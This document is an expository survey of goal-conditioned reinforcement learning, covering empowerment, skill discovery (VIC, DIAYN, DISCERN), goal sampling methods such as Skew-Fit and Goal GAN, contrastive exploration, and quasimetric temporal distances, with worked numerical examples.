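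A proof came much later, in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) study *empowerment*, the highest mutual information that an agent can achieve between the policy it chooses to follow and the states it reaches later. They divide the state into three parts. The agent's actions change the first part, such as the position of the movable ball. The second part changes by itself but affects the first, like a gate on a timer that sometimes blocks the movable ball. The third part, such as the drifting ball, changes by itself and affects nothing that the agent controls.

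The proof first shows that the third part has the same future whatever the agent does, so it carries no information about which policy the agent followed. It then shows that a policy that reacts to the third part cannot reach any additional distribution of future states in the parts that matter. Therefore, at least one optimal set of policies ignores the third part. To show that the learned representation ignores it too, Bastankhah and colleagues must assume that the policies and the representation carry no unnecessary information. In practice, they did not need to enforce this. They trained METRA, a method of this family, on a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen scene shown as images, with random noise added to each. The representation varied at least about 1,000 times more with the relevant features than with the noise. The kitchen noise filled only a 10 by 10 pixel patch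 of a 64 by 64 pixel image, so this was an easier test than a crowd filling the background.

Bastankhah and colleagues also examine what information the representation keeps. The embedding of a final state groups together states that the same policies reach, which makes it well suited to goals. For example, a door might be open half the time, regardless of what the agent does. The same actions lead to "at the open door" and "at the locked door", so the two states get the same goal embedding, although the agent can do much more from one than from the other. The embedding provably keeps every feature that matters for control if the relevant part of the environment is deterministic and well enough connected, but it may lose some otherwise.

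### Control and correlation

Mutual information between an agent's actions and a variable can be high even when the agent does not control that variable. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) construct a case in which a hidden cause influences both the agent's actions and a distractor. The actions do not affect the distractor, but they can have higher mutual information with it than with a feature the agent does control. To identify the variables the agent controls, they run it for 80 episodes with random actions and 80 with a simple probing policy, whose actions rise and fall in waves and depend only weakly on what it observes. They then use a statistical test to check whether each observed variable behaves differently in the two sets. If a variable does not, they hide it from the agent in later training.

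This filter did as well as a perfect one in 11 of 12 settings. In the hardest version of a simulated reaching task, agents scored 907 with the filter, 8 with all the variables and 13 with the variables that had the highest mutual information. But the method tests variables one at a time, so an agent that sees only pixels would first need to turn them into meaningful variables.

DISCERN mostly avoids this problem because it draws its goals at random, so a goal and a final state cannot share a hidden cause. Its relabelled goals are the exception because they come from the episode itself, and the drifting ball's path links them to the final image. The problem is more serious in offline training, where the agent cannot randomise anything.

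### What DISCERN learned to reach

Warde-Farley and colleagues compared DISCERN with three other rewards, keeping the policy network and the hindsight relabelling the same:

- an autoencoder, which learned an embedding by reconstructing the same image features that DISCERN used;
- a WGAN discriminator, a network that learns to tell pairs of identical goal images from pairs consisting of a final image and a goal;
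- the pixel-by-pixel distance between the final image and the goal.

An attempt succeeded if every controllable dimension ended within 10% of its range from the value in the goal image. In the Atari games Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, these dimensions were the horizontal and vertical position of the player's submarine or character. DISCERN reached a large share of the goals in both games, and none of the other methods learned to do so reliably. In Seaquest, DISCERN matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, which it could not control directly.

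Neither the learned reward nor the relabelling was enough on its own. With relabelled goals only, the agent reached 12% of the goals in Seaquest and 11.4% in Montezuma's Revenge, about as many as an agent moving at random. With the learned reward but no relabelling, it reached 11.4% in Seaquest and 8% in Montezuma's Revenge.

The agents had to learn the simulated physics tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite from images. Each method attempted 100 goals 20 times per task. DISCERN did best on several tasks, but not all. In the cart-pole task, where a pole swings from a moving cart, DISCERN reliably matched the position of the cart but not the angle of the pole. Most of the goals showed the pole in an unstable position. The autoencoder agent matched both cart and pole when the pole hung down, and neither when it pointed up. In another task, DISCERN matched the pose of a finger but not the angle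 of a freely spinning object that the finger could push.

The objective may encourage such shortcuts. The teacher only has to pick one image out of five, which takes at most 2.3 bits. The cart's position will often be enough, and moving the cart is much easier than balancing the pole at a particular angle. Once the cart's position identifies most goals, learning to control the pole improves the teacher's guesses only a little. The learned goals can therefore leave out a feature because it is difficult to control, even if control is possible.

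On the manipulator, a robot arm with a gripper, no method reached more than a negligible share of the goals, although DISCERN controlled more of the individual dimensions than the others did. In DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment, DISCERN learned to match the position of the walls and the horizon in the goal image, but it did not learn to go to the place where the image was taken or to face the same way. Many places can produce an image with similar walls and horizon, so the agent could satisfy its own achievement function without doing what a person would expect from the picture.

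The scoring required people to know what the agent could control. Warde-Farley and colleagues wrote detectors for the submarine and the game character, and in the Control Suite they left out variables for objects the agent could not control. DISCERN did not have this information during training.

### Choosing which controllable features count

Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) show in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary distance reward is a special case of the same lower bound. If q is a bell curve around the final state with a fixed width σ, then log q is, up to a constant, the negative squared distance to the goal divided by 2σ². In their view, traditional goal-reaching uses an untrained classifier. The fixed classifier makes the reward stable but treats every dimension of the state as equally important, although controllability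 is often a matter of degree.

They then let the agent learn a separate width for each dimension. In one test, a point moved in two dimensions, and random gusts disturbed its movement in one of them. The learned width was 0.368 in the calm dimension and 1.648 in the windy one, so an error in the calm dimension counted about 4.5 times as much. In a version with ten dimensions, this agent reached the target in a calm dimension sooner than an agent with fixed widths. Errors in the windy dimension still counted, which seems right for a feature that the agent can influence but not control precisely.

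Other methods build controllability into the latent code. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) pairs each latent variable of an autoencoder with its own policy and trains that policy to change only that variable. In the two-ball scene, one policy might move the ball sideways and another up and down. This training also favours a disentangled code, which mutual information does not require. *CF-JEPA* applies the idea to planning. Given a goal image, the agent searches for actions using only the controllable part of the code, so differences in the uncontrollable part do not count as distance from the goal.

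An agent can also control many things that nobody would want as goals. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that an agent can achieve high empowerment by changing variables that are controllable but meaningless. They therefore measured empowerment in a version of the survival game Crafter only over the items the agent carried. If they had included health and hunger, a skill that lowered the agent's health would have counted as control. For a simulated four-legged robot with a ball, they tried measuring empowerment over all 42 variables, including joint angles, and over the ball's position alone.

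Ji and colleagues' agents learned to seek out states from which many skills are available, and in Crafter the agents built houses at night when enemies appeared. But the researchers had chosen the variables by hand. Controllability helps remove the drifting ball from the goal space, but it does not determine which remaining features are worth pursuing.

### Skills without a meaning in advance

DISCERN is closely related to *skill discovery*, in which the policy receives a code instead of a goal image. The code might be a number from 1 to 30. It has no meaning until training makes the agent behave differently for each number.

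In VIC, the method that Gregor and colleagues introduced, the agent draws a code Ω, acts, and ends in a state s_f. A classifier then estimates the code from the first and last states, and the reward is

log q(Ω | s₀, s_f) − log p(Ω | s₀).

In a simple grid world with 30 codes, each code came to stand for a different area of the grid. The assignment of codes to areas was arbitrary. Swapping codes 4 and 17 throughout would give an equally good solution, so neither assignment is wrong in the way that carrying the ball to the wrong side is.

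VIC was hard to train with neural networks. It also discouraged exploration, because when the agent reached an unfamiliar state, the classifier usually predicted the wrong code. The reward was then low, so the agent learned to avoid such states. Gregor and colleagues designed a second algorithm to deal with these problems and used it for the digit experiment.

In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) made the approach work on more complex simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, draws codes from a fixed uniform distribution. VIC could learn to favour some codes, so its agent kept practising those that already worked and soon used only a handful. DIAYN also applies the classifier to every state along the way, and rewards the policy for acting as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable. A highly random skill has to stay well away from the others, or the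 classifier will confuse them.

The main part of DIAYN's reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where z is the skill's code, p(z) is the probability of choosing that code, and q(z | s) is the probability a classifier assigns to it after seeing state s. With 20 equally likely codes, the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.05), or about 2.9, when the classifier gives the correct code a probability of 90%, and zero when it does no better than chance. A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but none of its skills moved it in a straight line. Nobody had specified any of these behaviours, and the only way to find out what a code did was to run it.

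| | VIC | DIAYN | DISCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | a code without a prior meaning | a code without a prior meaning | an image the agent has observed |
| How the agent draws it | from a learned or fixed distribution | from a fixed uniform distribution | uniformly from a buffer |
| What the classifier sees | first and last state | every state, one at a time | last state |
| When the reward comes | at the end | at every step | at the end |

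Skills only need to differ enough for the classifier to tell them apart. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) points out that VIC's objective does not reward the agent for travelling far. Thirty skills that end in neighbouring squares can score as well as thirty that spread across the whole grid. DISCERN's goal images do specify where the agent should go, but they come from the buffer, so they too show only places the agent has already seen.

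### When learning skills helps with reaching goals

It is not obvious why skills that are easy to tell apart should help an agent reach a particular goal later. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, prove that the two are connected, but that the connection depends on what counts as reaching a goal. They distinguish three definitions:

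- *persistent goal*: the agent receives a reward every time it is at the goal, and later rewards count for less;
- *exact timing*: the agent must be at the goal after exactly K steps;
- *opportunity window*: the agent must reach the goal at some point within K steps, preferably early.

These definitions can require different policies in the same environment. Suppose the agent has to cross a river. It can jump, which is quick but succeeds only 8% of the time, or take the bridge, which is reliable but slow. The best choice depends on the deadline and on how much the agent loses by arriving late. The differences disappear in some environments, for example when actions always have the same effect, because the shortest path is then optimal for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window.

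To compare the definitions, Modirshanechi and colleagues introduce *goal sensitivity*, which measures how much better an agent does at a goal when given that goal as its command than when given a random one. Suppose there are four possible states and the agent ends in the commanded one 70% of the time. With random commands, it would end in any particular state 25% of the time on average, so its goal sensitivity is 0.45. An agent that ignores its commands has a sensitivity of zero. For persistent goals and exact timing, average performance equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N, where N is the number of states, so maximising control in this sense also maximises performance. With an opportunity window, maximising one may not maximise the other, because an agent may pass through several goals on the way to one.

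The next result connects sensitivity to mutual information. For the agent with four goals and a 70% success rate under exact timing, the mutual information between goal and final state must be between 0.64 and 1.4 bits, out of a maximum of 2. Both limits rise with the success rate, so a high enough mutual information guarantees good performance. The upper limit holds only for a *consistent* agent, one that does at least as well at each goal when given that goal as when given any other. This condition excludes the agent that always carries the ball to the wrong side.

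To reach goals with its skills, the agent needs a rule that assigns a skill to each goal. The skills' mutual information is most closely tied to goal-reaching when the rule uses all the skills equally often. If the rule assigns the same few skills to most goals, the diversity of the others helps little.

Each definition also calls for a different measure of diversity. For exact timing, the matching measure is the mutual information between the skill and the final state. DISCERN, which Modirshanechi and colleagues list under exact timing, uses the corresponding quantity for goals. For persistent goals, the matching measure uses a state from a random later time, with earlier times more likely. Measuring diversity over whole trajectories can fail badly, because a set of skills could get a perfect score by taking 30 different routes to the same place, yet be useless to an agent that has to end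 up somewhere else. The best measure for opportunity windows is still an open question.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and treat every state as a possible goal. In the two-ball scene, a complete state includes the position of the drifting ball. An agent that always placed the movable ball correctly would still fail most of the time, because the drifting ball would rarely be where the goal specified. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest measuring the diversity of skills only over the parts of the state that matter for the goal. A person or a learning method would first have to decide which parts matter.

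## Which goals the agent chooses to practise

An agent with a good goal embedding can still practise the wrong goals if it draws them from a poor distribution. Suppose a robot arm stands in front of a door, and its embedding describes the angle of the door perfectly. Early in training the arm hardly ever moves the door, so nearly all of its stored images show the door closed. If the agent draws its goals evenly from these images, it will mostly practise leaving the door closed.

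RIG and the basic version of DISCERN both have this weakness, because their goals mostly resemble what the agent has seen most often. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) changes the goal distribution so that the agent practises rare outcomes more often.

### Diverse goals that the agent can reach

The method starts from two ways of writing the mutual information between the goal G and the final state S:

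H(S) − H(S | G) = I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

The left side is large for a well-trained agent. Such an agent can end up in many different states, so H(S) is high, but anyone who knows its goal can predict which one, so H(S | G) is low. An agent that moves at random may also have a high H(S), but its H(S | G) will not be low. The right side expresses the same quantity in a form that is easier to optimise. The agent can raise H(G) by setting itself diverse goals and lower H(G | S) by learning to reach them.

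Suppose the door has four positions. If an agent always chooses "closed" and always succeeds, H(G | S) is zero, but so is H(G), so the mutual information is zero. If it chooses each position equally often and always succeeds, the mutual information is 2 bits. DISCERN's reward is designed only to lower H(G | S), as in most goal-reaching methods. Skew-Fit raises H(G) and relies on an existing method to lower H(G | S), which in the image experiments was RIG.

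The uniform distribution has the highest entropy, so an agent with a list of every possible state could sample uniformly from it. An agent that receives only images has no such list. Almost every random array of pixels looks like static, and the agent cannot tell in advance which arrays show a real scene, so it has to build the uniform distribution from states it has already visited.

### Giving rare states more weight

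Skew-Fit repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws goals from its current goal distribution, pursues them and stores the states it visits.
2. A generative model q, trained in the previous round, estimates how common each stored state is. The state s then receives the weight w(s) = q(s)^α, where α is negative.
3. The algorithm draws a new dataset from the stored states, choosing each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
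4. It trains the generative model on the new dataset, and this model becomes the next goal distribution.

The exact correction would weight each state by 1/p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the agent reaches it. Calculating p would require an accurate model of both the environment and the policy, so Skew-Fit uses q instead. With α = −1 it weights each state by 1/q(s), with α = 0 it makes no correction, and values in between give a weaker correction.

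Suppose the door is closed in 80% of the stored images, ajar in 15% and wide open in 5%, and q estimates these frequencies correctly. With α = −0.5, each wide-open image gets a weight of 4.47 and each closed one a weight of 1.12. In the new dataset, the shares are about 59%, 26% and 15%, and the entropy rises from 0.88 to 1.36 bits. If the agent then reaches its goals in these proportions, the shares after the next round are about 46%, 30% and 23%. With α = −1, the three shares are equal after one round.

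Step 3 resamples the dataset because multiplying each image's contribution to the training loss by its weight could let one image with a tiny estimated density dominate an update. Pong and colleagues found that weighting the loss this way made updates extremely noisy when the weighting was strong, whereas resampling kept them almost as steady as ordinary training. They also trained models on a set of images in which the door was mostly closed, and tested them on a set with evenly spread door angles. The model with ordinary training scored 2.6 nats worse than one trained on evenly spread images, and the model trained with Skew-Fit scored 0.5 nats worse.

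In the image experiments, RIG's β-VAE is also the density model, so a single network provides the embedding, the reward and the estimate of what is rare. The rarity estimate therefore has the same bias as image reconstruction. If the network uses most of its capacity to encode a moving crowd in the background, an unusual arrangement of the crowd counts as rare, but a small block in a new place may not.

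### What the proofs assume

Pong and colleagues prove two lemmas about this procedure. The first covers any continuous rule that turns one distribution over a compact set of states into another and raises the entropy unless the distribution is already uniform. If such a rule is applied repeatedly, the entropy converges to its maximum. The entropy never falls and cannot exceed that of the uniform distribution, so it must converge, and continuity rules out converging to any lower value.

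The second lemma says when reweighting raises the entropy even though q is inaccurate. It requires that q give some probability to every state the agent reaches, and that

Cov[log p(S), log q(S)] > 0,

so states that are in fact common must tend to be common according to q. Some range of α just below zero then raises the entropy. The reason is that the slope of the entropy at α = 0 is exactly minus this covariance, so a small step in the negative direction increases it.

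The lemma does not give the size of that range, and the limit can matter. Suppose q overestimates how often the door is closed, and gives the three door positions probabilities of 98.9%, 1% and 0.1% instead of 80%, 15% and 5%. With α = −1, 76% of the new dataset shows the door wide open and 1% shows it closed, and the entropy is 0.87 bits, slightly lower than before. With α = −0.5, the entropy rises to 1.53 bits. This is why Skew-Fit has an adjustable α, although α = −1 worked well in most of the experiments.

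The proof needs further assumptions to get from the lemmas to a uniform goal distribution. The agent must have some chance of reaching every valid state, since reweighting cannot produce an image that the agent has never seen. Each round must supply unlimited data. The final states must also be at least as varied as the goals, and they will not be if the policy has not yet learned to open the door. The continuity condition measures the distance between two distributions only by their difference in entropy, so two distributions with equal entropy must still have equal entropy after the next round. Reweighting with an α between −1 and 0 does not guarantee this. A separate proof avoids the continuity condition, but it requires q to be exact and the agent to reach goals in the same proportions as it sets them.

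### From four rooms to a real door

The first experiment tested the goal distribution alone. The agent started in one room of a simulated four-room space, and the researchers gave it a policy that reached any goal it set, with a small random error. When the agent drew goals evenly from past states, most of them stayed near the start. With Skew-Fit, the goals spread until they covered all four rooms almost uniformly.

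Pong and colleagues next tested Skew-Fit on a simulated four-legged robot in a labyrinth, where it had to learn to walk while it chose its goals. They compared Skew-Fit with hindsight relabelling, a network that proposes goals of medium difficulty, a bonus for visiting new states, and DISCERN's method of drawing goals from a buffer. They combined DISCERN's buffer with the same learning algorithm they used for Skew-Fit, so the comparison did not depend on DISCERN's learned reward. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The other goal-setting methods mostly chose goals close to the start, and the bonus for new states overwhelmed the reward for reaching the goal.

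Three further tasks used camera images of a simulated arm that could open a door, push a puck or pick up a ball. Skew-Fit ended closer to the test goals than all the alternatives, which now included RIG by itself and the complete DISCERN method. On the pushing task, it halved the final distance compared with drawing goals evenly from past images. On the picking task, the arm sometimes lifted the ball by accident under every method, but with most of them it hardly lifted the ball more often as training went on. After a few accidental lifts, Skew-Fit began to set goals with the ball in the air, and the arm lifted it more and more often.

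In a test with a real robot arm and door, the agent received no goals, demonstrations or task reward. With RIG alone, the arm began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always reached the requested angle after five and a half. Its final success rate was 95%. The researchers judged by eye whether the door ended at the angle shown in the goal image.

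### A screen full of rare images

In all of these scenes, an outcome was rare because it was hard to reach, but an outcome can also be rare because it is random. Suppose the door has three positions, and a television in the room shows one of 1,000 random pictures whenever the agent switches it on. A uniform distribution over all 1,003 images has an entropy of 9.97 bits, and 99.7% of the goals are television pictures.

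The full mutual information would not favour these goals. The agent cannot choose the picture, so the one on the screen at the end does not indicate which of the 1,000 was the goal. H(G | S) is 9.94 bits, which leaves 0.03 bits of mutual information, compared with 1.58 bits for an agent that used only the three door positions as goals and always reached them. But Skew-Fit raises H(G) without checking whether the agent can reach the goals it adds. The conditions of the proof do not exclude the television either, because its random pictures make the final states as varied as the goals.

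In the television test by Kovač and colleagues, the agent chose a higher share of television goals with α = −0.25 than with α = −0.75. The theory would suggest that the stronger weighting, α = −0.75, is more vulnerable, but the share varied a great deal between runs, especially with α = −0.25. Choosing the television wasted practice, and performance on other goals declined as the agent kept choosing it.

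This weakness affects maximum-entropy exploration in general. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) lists such random screens among the problems its method is not well suited to. Random screens remain a standard test. In *CIG* (2026), for example, a robot in a maze has an action that recolours the walls at random, so it can produce endless new images without going anywhere.

One remedy is to measure entropy over fewer features. *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a function to extract from each state the goal it fulfils, and works with the distribution of these *achieved goals*. If this function returns only the angle of the door, the television adds no entropy. But somebody has to write the function, or the agent has to learn an embedding that leaves out the television.

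### Difficulty and progress

Other rules depend on how well the agent is doing. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposes *goals of intermediate difficulty*, which the current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. The agent gets no reward to learn from if it never reaches a goal, and has little left to learn if it always does. The exact limits made little difference in the paper's tests.

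Goal GAN uses two networks to propose goals of suitable difficulty, meaning that the agent's success rate on them falls within set limits. After each round of practice, the algorithm labels each goal as suitable or not. A discriminator learns to recognise suitable goals from these labels, and a generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator classifies as suitable. A third of the goals come from a store of earlier ones, so that the agent does not forget how to reach them. In a maze with several paths, the share of goals that a simple simulated agent could reach grew from 1.4% to 98% over 100 rounds. In the test with a four-legged robot, only about 20% of the generated goals were of suitable difficulty, but the agent still learned faster than with uniformly drawn goals.

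A learned predictor can also estimate the success rate, as in a version of Goal GAN described in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Colas and colleagues mention another signal, which is how much the estimates of several trained value functions differ. The estimates tend to be similar for goals that are much too easy or too hard and different for those in between.

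Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty excludes the television, because the chance of getting one particular picture is far below 10%, but it does not exclude every random outcome. In the two-ball scene, the agent achieves the goal "drifting ball on the left" half the time whatever the arm does, so the goal would always remain at intermediate difficulty. This goal violates Florensa and colleagues' assumption that, for any goal the agent can reach, some policy reaches it reliably.

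Learning progress, which Laversanne-Finot and colleagues used to choose between modules, handles this case better because a success rate that stays at 50% shows no progress. But estimating progress takes enough data. If the agent compares its last ten attempts with the ten before, chance alone produces an average difference of about 18 percentage points. With a thousand attempts in each set, the difference falls to about 2 points. The agent therefore has to pool attempts at many similar goals, and it needs a sensible way to group them.

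| Goal | Skew-Fit | Intermediate difficulty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare state the agent has never reached on purpose | often | no | rarely |
| Success rising from 20% to 40% | depends on its rarity | yes | often |
| Drifting ball on the left, success always 50% | yes | yes, indefinitely | rarely |
| One particular television picture | often | no | rarely |

The first row is the main argument for favouring rare states. Rules based on success have no data to use until the agent begins to succeed, while Skew-Fit can turn one accidental lift of a ball into a goal. GRIMGEP combines the two approaches, using learning progress to choose a group of images and Skew-Fit to choose an unusual image within it. Kovač and colleagues tested the role of learning progress by choosing groups at random instead, with a simpler rule for favouring rare images. The agent still avoided the television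 but stayed near its starting point, whereas with learning progress it went into the other rooms.

No comparison settles which rule is best overall. Goal GAN learned faster than an older method based on learning progress, Skew-Fit did better than Goal GAN's rule in the labyrinth, and adding learning progress improved Skew-Fit when there was a television. In each case, the researchers were testing their own new method in an environment that suited it.

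### Practising a single hard goal

The choice of goals matters less when the agent learns about many goals from every attempt. In Craftax, Matthews and colleagues drew goals uniformly at random from their list of 512. Their network updated all goals at once, so if the agent happened to achieve a difficult goal while pursuing another, the network could learn from that success and guide the agent when the difficult goal was later drawn.

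Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) went much further in *A Single Goal is All You Need* and gave the agent the same goal in every episode. A person chose one difficult final state, such as a peg inside a narrow hole, and the agent received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. It used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains embeddings to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from states in other trajectories. The agent still used other states as goals when it trained its policy on stored data, but it never pursued them in the environment.

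A random policy did not succeed once in 600,000 episodes on any of the three robot tasks. The single-goal agent took an average of 3,197 episodes to put a lid on a box for the first time, 9,329 to move a block between bins, and 15,895 to insert a peg. It first learned to move the arm, then to push the object, and finally to pick it up. It did considerably better than the same algorithm given a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Once the single-goal agent could reach its goal reliably, it visited few new positions.

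Liu and colleagues had expected this to fail. They ruled out the possibility that the benefit came from specialising in the test goal, because training the policy only on that goal made performance worse. Exploration was also much less effective when they replaced the value function's inner product of two embeddings with a single network that received the state, action and goal together.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain where the exploration comes from. Let ψ(s) be the embedding of a state and ψ(g) that of the goal. If the embedding of each state and action matches the average embedding of the states that follow, maximising the agent's objective is equivalent to maximising the discounted sum of

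ψ(s)·ψ(g).

The agent therefore receives an implicit reward for visiting states whose embeddings resemble that of the goal. At the start of training all embeddings are similar, so this reward is high for almost every state. When the agent visits a region without finding the goal, contrastive training has to distinguish the states there. The component they all share with ψ(g) doesn't help, and because the embeddings have a fixed length, training removes it to make room for differences. The implicit reward in the region falls to zero, and the agent moves on to regions where it is still high. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to ψ(g), which leads the agent back there.

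The proof for the first phase treats ψ(g) as fixed and assumes high-dimensional embeddings, large batches and a small learning rate. The evidence for the second phase is experimental. Bastankhah and colleagues observed both phases in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three pegs, using a table of embeddings in place of a neural network. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most became less similar to the goal, and afterwards they became more similar. When the researchers stored a separate similarity score for every pair of states instead of embeddings, the agent needed about 100 times as much data. The efficient exploration therefore comes from the short embeddings and does not require a neural network.

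The researchers also changed the embeddings directly. When they gave a patch of floor the same embedding as the goal, the agent made detours to it, even on attempts when it later reached the real goal. When they gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's embedding, −ψ(g), the agent avoided that room during training and testing and found another way to the goal.

With only one goal, H(G) is zero, so the mutual information is also zero. Under Skew-Fit's objective, this agent would score no better than one that does nothing. But mutual information describes a policy at one point in training, and the single-goal agent explores because its policy keeps changing: given the same command, it goes to different places as the embeddings change. In the four-room maze, drawing goals uniformly made exploration worse, because frequently visited states did not become dissimilar enough to the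 goal.

This method still does not replace an agent that chooses its own goals, because a person supplies the goal and exploration slows down once the agent can reach it. It is unclear how well the method works without a real goal. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze, it tried to approach the goal and got stuck, leaving many states unexplored. But in the later experiment with a table of embeddings, Bastankhah and colleagues used a random vector as the goal, and the agent went through all four rooms.

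Longer tasks may need planning as well. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) added intermediate waypoints to a contrastive agent, using more for more distant goals. The agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or a sequence of easier goals. Agents trained with two established exploration methods, which reward reaching states the agent cannot predict well, built no eight-cube towers in a billion steps. Park and colleagues' agent performed substantially worse with a fixed number of waypoints.

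### Seeking out uncertain futures

Contrastive embeddings can also drive exploration without any goal. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, introduced C-TeC, which rewards the agent for being in situations from which its future is hard to predict. One embedding describes the current state and action, another describes a state that occurs later in the same trajectory, and the reward is the distance between them. If the embeddings captured the probabilities perfectly, the expected reward would be

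H(S_f | s, a) + E[log p(S_f)],

where S_f is the future state and p(S_f) is how common that state is in the agent's stored experience. The first term favours uncertain futures, and the second favours familiar ones.

Suppose four areas of a maze each make up about a quarter of the stored experience, and a fifth area makes up 0.1%. A corridor that always leads to one of the four familiar areas gets 0 − 2 = −2 bits. A crossroads from which the agent goes to each of the four equally often gets 2 − 2 = 0. A passage that always leads to the rare area gets about −10 bits. Skew-Fit would favour the rare area, whereas this reward favours the crossroads. Real embeddings are imperfect, and the reward also rises wherever they fail to predict the future, which further encourages exploration.

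Random noise did not affect C-TeC's performance in a noisy-television test. If the screen changes at random at every step, its current picture does not help to match states with their futures, so training does not favour embeddings that encode it. The drifting ball would be a harder test because it moves gradually. Its current position helps to predict where it will be a moment later, so the embeddings would probably encode it.

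The C-TeC agent visited more distinct positions than three earlier exploration methods in two mazes and a robot-arm task. In one maze, a simulated humanoid learned to escape by jumping over the wall. The agent also unlocked more achievements than earlier methods in the simpler version of Craftax. These experiments did not use camera images. C-TeC also does not by itself produce a policy that a person can give a goal to. Pong and colleagues similarly criticise earlier exploration bonuses because the agent visits many states but does not learn to return to them on request.

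The closest competitor, ETD, rewards the agent for being many steps away from every state it has already visited in the episode. C-TeC did much better than ETD in the survival game Crafter and somewhat better in the humanoid maze, although C-TeC's results in the maze varied more. The two were about equal in a maze for a four-legged robot, and ETD did better with the robot arm. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that C-TeC does better in Crafter because it favours states that can lead to many possible futures, while ETD only measures how far the agent is from states it has already visited.

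## Goals described by how long they take to reach

Two places on opposite sides of a thin wall can look almost the same to a camera, although a robot may need hundreds of steps to get from one to the other. An embedding based on appearance puts them close together, so a reward based on distance in that embedding can lead the robot to the wrong side of the wall. *Temporal distance*, the smallest expected number of steps from one state to another, avoids this problem and has become the most common basis for learned goal embeddings. Kaelbling's 1993 method stored these distances in a table. Newer methods learn them with neural networks, often from camera images, and use them to build the goal embedding.

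Temporal distance depends on what the agent can do and how the environment responds. Repainting the walls changes every image but doesn't affect how long the robot takes to reach a goal, as long as the images still show where the robot is.

### A door that opens one way

In a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell in one step. Getting from B to C takes one step, and so does getting back. If a door between B and C opens only towards C, and a passage leads from D back to A in five steps, getting from B to C still takes one step, but the way back goes through D, the passage and A, and takes seven. Without the passage, the agent could never return, and the distance from C to B would be infinite.

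An ordinary distance, or metric, has to be the same in both directions. A *quasimetric* does not. It only has to satisfy

d(x, x) = 0 and d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

The second condition, the triangle inequality, holds for temporal distances because an agent travelling from x to z can always go through y. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that the lowest cost of reaching each goal from each state is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric describes the lowest costs in some environment. Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore doesn't rule out any possible set of lowest costs. The result applies only to optimal behaviour, because a suboptimal policy can violate the triangle inequality. For example, it might take ten steps from A to C when told to go there directly, but two in total when told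 to go to B first.

### Learning distances from recorded steps

The length of a recorded trajectory is an upper limit on temporal distance. If a robot took 12 steps to get from one state to another, the distance is at most 12. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses these lengths as a substitute for the true distance. The two are equal only when the recorded path was the shortest one.

Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), the method of Wang and colleagues, finds the shortest path from single steps. It trains a quasimetric network to make the average distance d(s, g) between random states as large as possible, while requiring

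d(s, s′) ≤ 1

for every recorded step from s to s′. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, which can move apart only until the shortest chain is tight. In the corridor, the steps from A to B and from B to C limit d(A, C) to 2, and the training objective pushes it up to 2. The two steps can come from different recordings, so the agent can learn the distance without ever having travelled from A to C.

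The researchers tested QRL on a simulated car that has to reach the top of a hill, where gravity and momentum make many movements hard to reverse. They divided the car's positions and speeds into a 160 by 160 grid to calculate the true distances. QRL learned these distances accurately from random driving, but several other learning methods and a version of QRL with a symmetric distance did not.

The derivation assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a risky action led to the goal once and to a dead end 99 times, the single success would still cap the estimated distance at 1 step, and the goal would seem much closer than it is.

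### Which states tend to follow

Contrastive learning starts from how often one state follows another. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from states drawn at random. One network embeds the current state and action as φ(s, a), another embeds the later state as ψ(g), and the classifier's score is their dot product. The algorithm picks the later states at random intervals, with short intervals more likely. A perfectly trained classifier would give the score

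φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)],

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of drawing g from the states that follow, and p(g) is how common g is overall.

Suppose cell C makes up 5% of all stored states, 20% of those that follow a step right from B, and 2.5% of those that follow a step left. The scores are ln 4 = 1.39 for right and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for left, so an agent in B with C as its goal moves right. The vector ψ(C) is the goal embedding, and the agent learns it without a reward function or image reconstruction. Liu and colleagues' single-goal agent used this algorithm.

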